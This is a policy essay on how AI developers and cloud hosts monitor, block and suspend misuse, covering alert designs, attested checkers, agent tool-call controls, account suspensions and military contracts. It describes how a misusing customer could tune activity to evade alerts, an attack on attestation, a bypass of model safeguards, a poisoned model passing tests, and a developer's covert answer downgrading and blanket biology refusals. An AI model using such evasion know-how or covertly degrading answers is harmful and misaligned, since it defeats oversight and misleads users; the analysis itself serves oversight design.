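The designs work best when the customer is the victim. If a thief is using a bank's login, or an employee is stealing client data, the bank's security team has a strong reason to act on an alert, and it probably knows more than Anthropic about what the real account holder should be doing. The same is true when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. Anthropic's checker also looks for this kind of behaviour.

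Suppose a licensed investigations firm secretly breaks into companies' computers for its clients, and its managers know. The firm pays its bills, its identity documents are real, and it passes Anthropic's eligibility check. The checker detects the break-in and sends a Safety Case to the firm's head of security, who is running the operation and now knows it has been detected.

An alert shows someone at a firm trying to evade detection which activity the checker connected. He can then change the timing or split the work between two accounts, and try again. If the alerts stop, he has found a method that works. A bank needs detailed alerts to investigate properly, but the same detail would help the firm evade detection, so the developer cannot make the alerts more useful to one without helping the other. The developer could delay alerts or leave some out for customers it suspects, but then an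 honest customer could not be sure of receiving all of its own.

OpenAI's system handles this case better because OpenAI would learn that the account had produced an alert, such as a high-severity cyberattack alert. It could then suspend the firm or ask for an explanation, but it could not check the explanation because the firm would choose which records to send and could send only innocent ones. A real security consultancy that tests its clients' networks would produce the same alert, and would have to disclose confidential work to show that it had done nothing wrong.

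What Anthropic would learn is less clear. The September announcement says flags go "directly to the customer", but not whether Anthropic gets a copy or a summary. Under its older zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. If it does the same under the new system, it would have roughly the same information as OpenAI. If those results cover only single requests, Anthropic would know that one request looked bad but would miss any pattern across requests, and detecting such patterns was the reason for storing content.

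On Bedrock and on Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the checker and the data stays in that company's environment. The cloud company might therefore learn of the firm's alerts when Anthropic does not. A buyer's lawyers should ask who receives alerts on each platform, because that determines who can enforce the rules.

They should also ask whether the new system is covered by a clause in Anthropic's current terms that allows it to keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag them, even when a customer has a zero-retention or HIPAA arrangement. Pogorelec's account of the new system includes no such exception. If the clause applies, Anthropic could store a customer's most sensitive prompts because a classifier misread them. If it doesn't, the investigations firm holds the only copy of the evidence against itself.

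The firm controls the storage account and the key, so it could delete that copy or make it unreadable just before an investigation. Anthropic's software would presumably detect that it could no longer read the traffic, and Anthropic could then refuse further requests. That would end the misuse but would not recover the evidence. A thief who had taken over a bank's cloud account as well as its Claude login could also delete the record or make it unreadable.

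Separate storage is also a problem when one attacker uses many customers' accounts. Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. If an attacker ran such an operation through stolen logins at ten companies, each company would hold a tenth of the record under its own key. A checker could compare alerts from all ten only if somebody collected them in one place, and Anthropic's design sends them to ten different security teams.

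None of this makes the systems worse than plain zero retention, which keeps no record and relies on checks of single requests. Those checks continue under these systems. They do allow less oversight than the June rule, under which a reviewer outside the firm could have opened its prompts. How much that matters depends on how well Anthropic screens the organisations it lets in, and it has published little about its screening standard. I think it is worth sending the developer a category-and-severity signal, which would reduce an honest hospital's privacy very little.

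### Putting the checker in protected memory

With both systems, the customer has to take the provider's word that only its software, not its employees, reads the content. Confidential computing could let the customer test part of that claim.

A confidential machine encrypts a program's memory with keys that stay inside the processor, so the host's staff and management software can access only encrypted data. Recent AI chips can do the same, and the link between them and the main processor is encrypted too, so a whole language model can run this way.

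Encryption alone does not show the customer which program is running on the machine, and that program could be emailing every prompt to an engineer. Attestation lets the customer check. As the machine starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it with a secret key that the chip maker built into the processor. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version the customer has approved. It sends the key that unlocks the hospital's records only if both checks pass.

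A checker can run inside the same protected memory as the model, because it is also a program. Both would read the prompts there, and only an alert would come out. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads a team at OpenAI that builds private infrastructure, argued for this approach in a conference talk. According to Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy*, encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong safety checks without routine human access. The August preview of Private Safety Processing mentions neither confidential computing nor attestation, so customers cannot assume that it uses them.

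The alert can be small enough to reveal almost nothing. If there are 20 categories and 4 levels of severity, there are 80 possible alerts, and each one carries at most:

log₂(20 × 4) ≈ 6.3 bits

That is less than the 8 bits a computer normally uses to store one letter, so nobody could reconstruct a patient's chart from it. But a single bit could reveal a senator's diagnosis if the checker had a category for "mentions this senator's cancer". The customer therefore has to know what the checker looks for as well as how much it sends. A hash of a neural network can confirm that the file is the one somebody approved, but it doesn't show what the network looks for.

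The same method could help on raw infrastructure, where the host could not tell the fraud gang from the hospital. A host could require customers to run an approved model with an approved checker, and refuse to run them if the hash was wrong. The host would then learn that the gang's account had triggered fraud alerts, without reading the hospital's messages. The gang would have a strong incentive to move to a host without this requirement, and a hospital might object to running a program it did not choose.

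Confidential computing leaves metadata exposed. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that an eavesdropper could often recognise the topic of a chatbot conversation from the size and timing of encrypted packets. A host can also still switch off a machine that uses confidential computing.

The protection is weakest against someone with physical access to the hardware, which the host owns. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for under $1,000, attached it to a server's memory, and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys used for attestation. An attacker with an attestation key can forge the proof that the customer relies on. Chip makers do not claim that these products protect against physical attacks. A dishonest employee would still need some skill and time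 alone with the right server, so the technology makes snooping much harder than a log-in screen does, but a defence ministry that distrusts the host itself should seek stronger protection.

Tetali lists several unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Appeals are difficult because, as the investigations firm showed, nobody outside can see whether the checker was right. Incidents are difficult because the machine is designed to keep engineers from seeing prompts. If the checker starts flagging every toxicology ward in the country, they need to see some of those prompts to find out why.

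Updates may be the hardest of the three. When researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic had to train a new classifier. Every new version has a new hash. If each hospital must approve it first, attackers can keep using the old weakness until it does, and most hospitals could not judge a classifier anyway. But if hospitals accept whatever the developer signs, the developer can change what the checker reports without asking them. Apple publishes the software for its own confidential AI servers in a public log, and its devices send data only to servers running software in that log. Outside researchers can then inspect each version. If a checker had to be released the same afternoon, though, they would probably inspect it only after it had started reading patients' records.

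## Blocking requests, stopping agents and suspending accounts

A host or developer that suspects misuse has seven main ways to respond. The table ranks them by how much they interrupt the customer's work, leaving aside cut-offs that a government orders.

| Response | What the customer loses | What the host must know first | How the customer can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one request | One answer | The text resembles a forbidden subject | Retry, or send support the request's ID |
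| Switch to a weaker model | Some quality | The same | The same, or apply for special access |
| Deny a tool call | One action | Which agent is calling which tool, and what the rules allow | Change the rule, if the customer wrote it |
| Slow a user's answers | Time | One user may be breaking the rules | Wait for the check, or complain to support |
| Disable one model or service | Everything that depends on it | Violations keep recurring, or the customer won't explain them | Answer the warning or enquiry |
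| Suspend or close the account | Everything on that cloud | The customer has broken the contract or poses a risk | Appeal to the host, then sue |
| Go to court | Possibly its website and its anonymity | Enough evidence to persuade a judge | Defend the case |

A host generally needs better evidence for more drastic measures. Account suspension is the worrying exception, because a host's software can impose it within seconds on a mistaken suspicion.

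### Refusing, downgrading and delaying

When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, the customer's software gets a reply labelled with a reason such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic's own apps then automatically pass the request to a weaker Claude model, but a hospital that builds its own agent has to set up that switch itself. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal arrives with the same success code as an ordinary answer, and only a separate field marks it as a refusal. If the hospital's software checks only the code, it could record a task as finished when the model had returned nothing.

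After a switch, if the hospital uses Anthropic's automatic retry system, later questions in the same conversation normally also go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. According to Anthropic's support site, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. An old note in a patient's chart could therefore trigger a block, and the doctor might not know what to reword.

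The doctor would at least know about the switch. When Fable came out in June 2026, Anthropic's policy was to make the model less effective, without telling the user, on requests about developing frontier language models. After an outcry it apologised and made the switch visible, as the programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog. The policy did not concern medicine, but hidden weakening would be far more dangerous there than a refusal, because a doctor who received a deliberately worse answer would have no reason to distrust it and nothing to appeal against.

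OpenAI may also delay an answer to run more checks if it suspects that a user is breaking its policies. It then either releases the answer or stops the request before any text appears. This measure is fairly mild because it only delays innocent users.

A customer that thinks a block is mistaken can ask OpenAI's support team to review it. OpenAI asks for the safety message, the time, the request ID if there is one, and a short description with confidential details removed, so a hospital can request a review without disclosing a patient's chart.

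### Legitimate work that filters block

AWS acknowledges that safety mechanisms "can't distinguish between malicious intent and legitimate business need". Its public-sector article *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* gives the examples of police analysts reviewing threatening messages, healthcare providers processing notes from crisis interventions, and companies moderating users' posts. All of them may need a model to process material that looks dangerous because of its subject.

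A block on Bedrock can come from the model, which its developer has trained to refuse some requests, from the developer's policy, which forbids certain uses, or from AWS's abuse detection. AWS suggests that customers first check whether the developer's policy permits their work. Some developers restrict surveillance, facial recognition or predictive policing. They may grant exceptions to some restrictions, but a few are absolute. AWS then recommends testing several models on realistic examples and measuring how often each refuses, on which subjects, and whether small changes in wording affect the result.

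This advice is useful for choosing a model, especially the breakdown by subject, because a low average can hide frequent refusals in one kind of work, as it did with the toxicology ward's false alarms. It is less useful once a service is running. A crisis worker whose note is refused at two in the morning cannot start comparing models, and AWS offers no quick way to have a person reconsider the refusal. Changing models also wouldn't help if AWS's own abuse detection caused the block. A crisis service needs a second model it has already tested, and staff who can do the work without either model.

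Developers sometimes block legitimate work on purpose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and its classifier could not yet tell harmless questions from dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier, released on 7 August, cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. A clinic that previously had 100 requests a week passed to the weaker model would now have about 15, if its questions resembled those in the tests.

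The improvement mainly helps with everyday medicine, such as interpreting blood tests. Anthropic still sends toxicology and virology requests to the weaker model, so the poisons ward gains less than a general practice. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme that gives life-science professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards. Its approach was reasonable given the risk of a weapon that could kill thousands, but hospitals bore part of the burden of an unfinished classifier for two months.

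### Which of an agent's actions a host can stop

An agent acts through tool calls, and a host can block a call only if the call depends on something the host controls. Suppose the hospital's agent tries to send a new antibiotic dose to the pharmacy. If the call goes through the host's gateway, the host can block it there. If the pharmacy system accepts only callers with an access token (a temporary pass) from the host's identity service, the host can refuse to issue the token.

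But the hospital may run the agent's software on its own server and store a password for the pharmacy system there. A host that runs the model could withhold the tool call if a filter caught it in time. Once the call has reached the hospital's server, the host cannot recall it and can only refuse the agent's next request.

OpenAI monitors agents for signs that they are moving data, opening data or destroying something in a way the user may not have intended, and it can stop the conversation. The monitoring runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step in advance, so, as OpenAI warns developers, a harmful action may already have finished before the conversation is stopped. Stopping the conversation does not undo earlier actions, and OpenAI provides no general way to resume it.

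If OpenAI stopped an agent halfway through updating 200 patients' records, the hospital would have to find out which 100 or so had changed. The alert might not help much. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* explains that the "request_paused" field shows only whether the system registered a block, not whether the agent stopped. Customers with zero data retention get the general category but not the written description that other customers receive.

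### Rules the customer writes and rules the host imposes

The main cloud providers have all added controls for agents, but the customer writes most of the rules. AWS made the policy service for its agent gateway generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The customer writes rules in Cedar, AWS's permissions language, or describes them in English for software to translate.

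An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits a refund only if the user is John and the amount is below $500. A hospital could cap antibiotic doses in the same way. The rule can use the caller's identity and the details in the call, so a rule about kidney function would work only if the agent included the blood result in its order to the pharmacy. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says the software can detect rules that are too permissive or that no call could satisfy, but the software cannot detect that a hospital has chosen the wrong maximum dose.

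Google Cloud also uses a gateway. By default it blocks remote tools that the customer has not registered, and the customer can run the permission checks in a trial mode that records violations without blocking them. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, the gateway can examine the details of a call only if the call uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools. Older hospital software may not use MCP. In that case, the hospital could approve or block the pharmacy system as a destination, but the gateway could not tell a stock check from a new prescription.

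Microsoft relies more on its identity service, Entra. An administrator can disable one agent, or temporarily stop every agent in the organisation from getting new tokens. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* recommends running the wider ban in report-only mode first, because it may break agents already in use and some of Microsoft's own products. Entra can ask a suspicious human user for a second proof of identity, but it can only allow or block an agent that acts under its own identity, because there is no user to respond.

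Entra normally checks its rules when it issues or renews a token. An agent with a valid token may therefore keep working for a while after an administrator blocks it, unless the system it uses supports faster checks. Entra's rules don't apply at all to an agent that uses an ordinary password or an API key (a secret code that identifies a program).

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
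| What the customer controls | Which tools an agent may call, and with what inputs | Which tools and destinations an agent may reach | Which agents may get access tokens |
| If no rule permits a call | The policy service denies it | The gateway blocks it | Entra issues the token, unless a rule forbids it |
| What escapes the control | Calls that bypass the gateway | Calls that bypass the gateway | Access by API key |
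| What the host imposes anyway | Abuse detection and possible suspension | Abuse monitoring, with exemptions | Abuse monitoring and possible restrictions |

Defaults matter because many hospitals will never change them. Classmethod's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) describes AWS's system as "default-deny", so if a customer forgets to write a rule, the agent can't act, whereas in Entra it can. An agent that can't act is a nuisance that staff will soon report, but nobody may notice an agent with too much access until it does harm.

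Customers can also control agents on their own computers, which a host normally cannot reach. In May 2026 Microsoft began selling Agent 365, which finds and manages an organisation's agents, for $15 per user per month (Microsoft, 2026). Early customers could use it to detect and block OpenClaw, an agent that employees install on their own machines. Microsoft planned a June preview of software to halt coding agents that tried to steal data while running. A customer such as a hospital decides whether to install Microsoft's software on its laptops and what to block.

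The hospital can rewrite its own dose limit in a few minutes, but it cannot edit the rules that the host imposes. It has to persuade OpenAI or AWS to lift a suspension.

### When the host cuts off a model or an account

When it introduced GPT-5, OpenAI described how it responds in stages to an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level. It first returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. AWS can disable one model or all of Bedrock if a customer fails to answer its enquiries. Microsoft disabled particular services for an Israeli military unit while leaving others running.

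If a hospital attaches a "safety identifier" to each request, a code for the member of staff who sent it, OpenAI may suspend one person suspected of misusing the model for cyberattacks instead of the whole organisation, after warnings and a human review. The code need not reveal the person's name. OpenAI also blocks identifiers for high-confidence violations and says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". Its general policy is to reverse enforcement when an appeal succeeds, but a nurse whose code it blocked by mistake could presumably win an appeal and still need a new code.

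Suspending a whole account can do far more damage than the host expects. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud's software mistakenly suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs other businesses' websites and programs. TechRadar reported that the same automated sweep affected other customers without warning, and that Google lifted Railway's suspension nine minutes after the problems began. Railway's customers still had an outage of about eight hours, because restoring the account did not restart everything that depended on it.

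Railway's machines at AWS and in its own data centres ran normally throughout, but customers couldn't reach them because the connections relied on Google, according to webhosting.today (2026). A hospital with backup machines in two Google regions would have the same weakness. InfoQ (2026) pointed out that spreading work across regions protects against a fire or power cut, but not against the host suspending the account that all the regions share.

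### Alert, hold or block

The hospital's agent sends 60 drug orders an hour without a doctor's signature. Suppose a checker flags one of them as possibly the wrong dose. The best response depends on how likely the dose is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong dose would do, and how much harm the interruption would do.

Suppose that losing the agent for one hour does 1 unit of harm. Staff would have to process 60 orders by hand, so sending one order to a doctor does about 1/60 of a unit. Suppose also that a wrong dose does 5 units of harm, that never getting a needed antibiotic does 2, and that a doctor who checks an order always decides correctly. These numbers are invented, and a real hospital would have to estimate its own.

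If p is the probability that the flagged order is wrong, letting it through does an expected harm of 5p. Holding it for a doctor is better when:

5p > 1/60, so p > 1/300

The hospital should therefore hold an order if there is at least a 1 in 300 chance that it is wrong. Below that, it should let the order through and send an alert for someone to read later. Some mistakes never justify a hold, because even a certain mistake would do less harm than the interruption. An example is booking a routine appointment at an inconvenient time, with a harm of 0.01 units.

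Blocking the order without asking anyone does an expected harm of 2(1 − p), because the dose may be right and the patient may need it. This beats a hold only when p is above about 99%. If no doctor is available, the choice is between blocking the order and letting it through, and blocking is better when:

5p > 2(1 − p), so p > 2/7, or about 29%

Stopping the whole agent for an hour over one doubtful order makes little sense, because holding only that order prevents the same injury and does a sixtieth of the harm. Stopping the agent makes more sense when the error will repeat. Suppose a faulty update may be causing the agent to get one order in ten wrong, and staff would otherwise take an hour to notice. In that hour, the fault would cause 6 wrong doses, or 30 units of harm. A one-hour pause does 1 unit of harm, so it is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 1/30, or about 3%.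 A suspension that takes eight hours to undo, like Railway's, does 8 units of harm, so the chance would have to be above 8/30, or about 27%.

A host should therefore pause an agent in a way that the hospital can reverse quickly, and should almost never close an account because of a suspected clinical error. It should also let the hospital set the dose rules, because they depend on how ill the patient is, how busy the pharmacy is and whether a doctor is free, none of which the host knows. If the hospital held too many orders, tired doctors would start approving them unread.

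AWS's policy language can permit or forbid a call but cannot hold it for review. The hospital would have to build that step itself. It could forbid the agent to send unusual doses directly and give it a separate tool that puts them in a doctor's queue.

The host knows more than the hospital about some threats, such as someone using a stolen login to attack other companies. The hospital's estimate would not include the people at risk in that case, because they are outsiders. Even so, the host can usually revoke that login and phone the hospital, which interrupts one user instead of every ward.

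### Amazon and Parler

AWS had hosted Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, since 2018. On 9 January 2021, three days after supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol, AWS told Parler it would suspend all services just before midnight the next day. AWS had received reports that Parler was leaving up posts that incited violence, and concluded that the company had no effective way to follow AWS's rules. The evidence was on Parler's own site, so AWS did not need to inspect the company's stored data. Parler admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

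Parler sued on 11 January and asked for an order restoring its service. It argued that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) rejected that argument. The next clause allowed AWS to end the contract immediately if it had the right to suspend the customer, and any breach gave AWS that right. Parler had not denied that its users' posts broke the rules.

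Parler also accused AWS of conspiring to help Twitter, a competitor, by leaving Twitter online despite similar posts there. Judge Barbara Rothstein found no evidence of a conspiracy and noted that AWS did not host Twitter's main service. Parler made no First Amendment claim because the US constitution's protection of free speech restrains the government, not private companies. The judge refused the order on 21 January but did not dismiss the lawsuit. Rosenblatt (2021), in *Parler loses early legal battle*, reported that Parler was by then relying on a Russian-owned service for a basic website.

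A hospital would have a better case than Parler in some respects. Parler said the suspension threatened it with extinction, but conceded that money could compensate for much of the harm. Money cannot undo a patient's injury, and a judge would probably see more public interest in keeping a hospital running than in restoring violent posts. The hospital would still have to show that it was likely to win its claim, and AWS's current terms still allow immediate suspension for several reasons. The ruling came ten days after Parler went offline, which is longer than a hospital could wait to get its agent back.

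### Microsoft and the stolen credentials

Suspending an account is a poor remedy when its owner is a victim. In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' API keys for its Azure OpenAI service to produce illicit images. It found that the keys had been stolen from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Suspending those customers' accounts would have stopped the misuse, but it would have punished the customers and left the thieves free to steal more keys.

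Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia court in December 2024. Microsoft alleges that the group changed what AI services would produce and resold access, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft could not have shut down a website important to the operation through its control of Azure, but the court let it seize the site. The court unsealed the filings in January 2025, and on 27 February Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four of the defendants, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

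Microsoft says the seizure led some members to blame one another and to send tips to its lawyers, which suggests that the case disrupted the group. Microsoft also claims the lawsuit will deter others, but that is harder to test. About five months passed between the discovery and the lawsuit, and two more before Microsoft publicly named anyone, so a court case can only supplement faster measures such as revoking the stolen keys. Microsoft was also preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the US and abroad.

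### Whether hosts should have to serve everyone

Parler had no good evidence that AWS was favouring a competitor, but a large host could favour one. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of the market and supply, invest in and compete with their own customers. Moving to another cloud is difficult, and outages have grounded flights and halted government services. Ramzanali therefore wants the US to pass a law with neutrality requirements for cloud companies.

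People who see hosts as utilities think they should serve every lawful customer on equal terms. An electricity company may cut off a clinic that doesn't pay its bill, but not one whose treatments its managers dislike. Customers such as hospitals cannot bargain with a host as equals, and few could replace it quickly. On this view, courts and legislators should decide which uses of a computer are unacceptable, because the public can hold them to account.

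The opposing view is that a host is a private business and shares some responsibility for what it knowingly helps others do. Judge Rothstein accepted AWS's argument that forcing it to host violent posts would interfere with its efforts to keep its services from promoting violence. A duty to serve lawful customers also doesn't settle who decides what is lawful before a trial. If a host had to wait for a conviction, a fraud gang could keep its account for years.

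The comparison with electricity fits rented machines better than models. Electricity is the same whatever the customer does with it, but a model can itself write a fraudulent email, so the company that runs it has a stronger reason to refuse. Refusal also usually does less harm with models than with rented machines. A toxicology ward that cannot use one model may be able to use another on the same platform that day, while moving all its records to a different cloud could take months.

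A neutrality law might not have kept Parler online, since a neutral host could still enforce the same rules against everyone, and Parler did not deny breaking them. Parler would have needed a notice period that AWS could not override. A duty of equal treatment would not have helped Railway, because Google Cloud had no objection to its business. A rule that a person must contact the customer before software suspends an account would have been more useful to Railway, and would also be more useful to a hospital.

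## Enforcing use rules against military and intelligence customers

A hospital has little power to change its host's rules, but a defence ministry can often dictate the contract, keep the host's staff away from its systems, and punish a host that refuses its terms. The ministry's work is also secret, so the host may never learn that the ministry has broken the acceptable-use policy.

To enforce a limit on use, a provider needs the right to set it, a way to notice a breach, and a way to stop one. It may have some of these without the others. Suppose an army rents storage and a translation model under a contract that forbids mass surveillance of civilians. If the host cannot see what the army translates, it may be able to switch off the service but would not know when to. If an employee learns that the files are recordings of civilians' phone calls, the host can act, unless it has promised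 never to suspend the army's account. If the army runs its own copy of the model on a closed network, the developer may have a valid contract and learn of a breach from a newspaper, but it cannot switch off the army's copy.

### Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry

Microsoft supplied Israel's defence ministry with software, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation. In May 2025, after employees and the public raised concerns about press reports from the war in Gaza, Microsoft published the results of an internal review and of fact-finding by an unnamed outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft (2025) reported finding no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms.

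In the same statement, Microsoft said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what happened in the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supported. Its finding of "no evidence" was therefore weak, even if every employee had answered honestly.

In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave Israel emergency help with rescuing hostages, outside the normal contract, and approved some requests while refusing others. It could judge those requests because the government had to ask for the help, whereas a customer that rents ordinary storage doesn't have to explain what it will keep there.

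On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, citing several people, reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to store phone calls it had collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid this use. Nine days later the company announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy, and promised to publish the factual findings.

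The review was still open in September when Smith told employees, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry. The reviewers had examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not anything the ministry stored. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

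Storage records alone could not have shown what the ministry was keeping. A petabyte is 10^15 bytes, and telephone-quality sound takes about 8,000 bytes a second, so a petabyte holds:

10^15 ÷ (8,000 × 3,600) ≈ 35 million hours of calls

It also holds about 440,000 hours of video at 5 megabits a second, roughly what 50 drone cameras would record if they ran all year. Storage would cost the same in either case.

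The Guardian's sources had described what was in the files, so Microsoft's reviewers could compare those descriptions with the records. Smith thanked the newspaper for reporting based on sources outside Microsoft, who had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft's internal messages may also have been useful, since engineers who help a customer move its data often learn what the data is for.

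Microsoft thus had the right and the means to act in May but lacked the information to do so. Smith said two principles guided the review: Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not read customers' content in this type of investigation. If it keeps strictly to the second, it will seldom discover such surveillance unless someone discloses it, so a more discreet customer might have kept its services.

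No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group led by current and former Microsoft workers, welcomed the decision but objected that most of the company's work for the Israeli military would continue. Smith confirmed that the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. He did not name the unit or say how many subscriptions the company had disabled. The Guardian identified the unit as Unit 8200, which handles signals intelligence. It reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to AWS. If so, the surveillance probably continued without Microsoft's involvement.

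### Project Nimbus and US immigration enforcement

Google and Amazon may have less freedom to act than Microsoft had. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In October 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the contract forbids the companies from suspending or restricting the government's use of their services, even if that use breaks their usual terms. The report relied on leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry.

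Google has said that Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service, and that the contract is not aimed at military or classified work relevant to weapons or intelligence. This does not necessarily contradict the leaked documents, because a ministry could agree to follow Google's rules even if Google had agreed not to cut it off for breaking them.

Google and Amazon run the machines, so they could still turn them off, but on the reported terms they would risk breaching their contract if they did so over misuse. If Unit 8200 stored its recordings with AWS under Nimbus, and AWS learned what Microsoft had learned, AWS could not respond as Microsoft did without that risk. A government would understandably want such a clause so that it doesn't lose its records because of a protest at a foreign company's headquarters, but the clause would also protect unlawful uses.

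Microsoft faced a similar question in the US in February 2026, when the Guardian, again citing leaked documents, reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had more than tripled the data it kept on Microsoft's servers in the six months to January. Microsoft replied that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians and that it did not believe ICE was engaged in it. It also called on Congress, the executive and the courts to set clear legal limits on law enforcement's use of new technology.

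Microsoft was applying the same rule it had applied to the Israeli ministry. The growth in storage did not show that ICE had broken the rule, but Microsoft's belief is not strong evidence that ICE had followed it, because Microsoft had also found no breach by the Israeli ministry in May 2025, after two reviews, and then cut off services four months later.

### Anthropic's two limits

A lawsuit has made Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon unusually easy to examine. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out mostly undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through Anthropic's partners.

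The commercial version of Claude has filters that can intervene during use. Claude Gov has only limited monitoring software, which gives prompts a risk score. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the software cannot block a request or change how the model behaves. The court also accepted what Anthropic had told an appeals court in April, that it has no visibility and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed a model. The court therefore described Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon as a "purely contractual limit".

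By January 2026 that policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and the use of Claude in weapons that kill without human control.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the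 Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon complained that Anthropic wanted a say in operations, and an account from Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, supports this. He stated that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but for an officer in the middle of an operation, having to call a supplier is much worse than having a rule known in advance.

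Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. He did not claim that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses, or he would label it a supply-chain risk and so exclude it from military work. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, under which the government might force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because he was proposing to exclude Claude as a danger and also to demand it as indispensable.

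Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

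### What the courts decided

Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In San Francisco, the Pentagon relied on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The Pentagon offered no evidence that the company could do either. Anthropic cannot patch a deployed model like ordinary software, so any change requires a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it.

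The Pentagon then changed its argument. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut off access during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions, and by the summer the government's lawyers warned that Anthropic might "poison" a new version.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial. The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin read it as covering covert attacks, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had considered less drastic measures, which the law required him to do. The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

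The fear of a poisoned model is more reasonable than the fear of a remote switch, because testing cannot rule it out. Suppose the Pentagon tests a model on 3,000 realistic requests and it handles all of them properly. A model that fails each request with probability p has a (1 − p)^3,000 chance of passing every test, which is above 5% when p is below about 0.1%. A model with a failure rate of about 0.1% could therefore pass by luck and then fail about 50 times a day if it received 50,000 requests a day.

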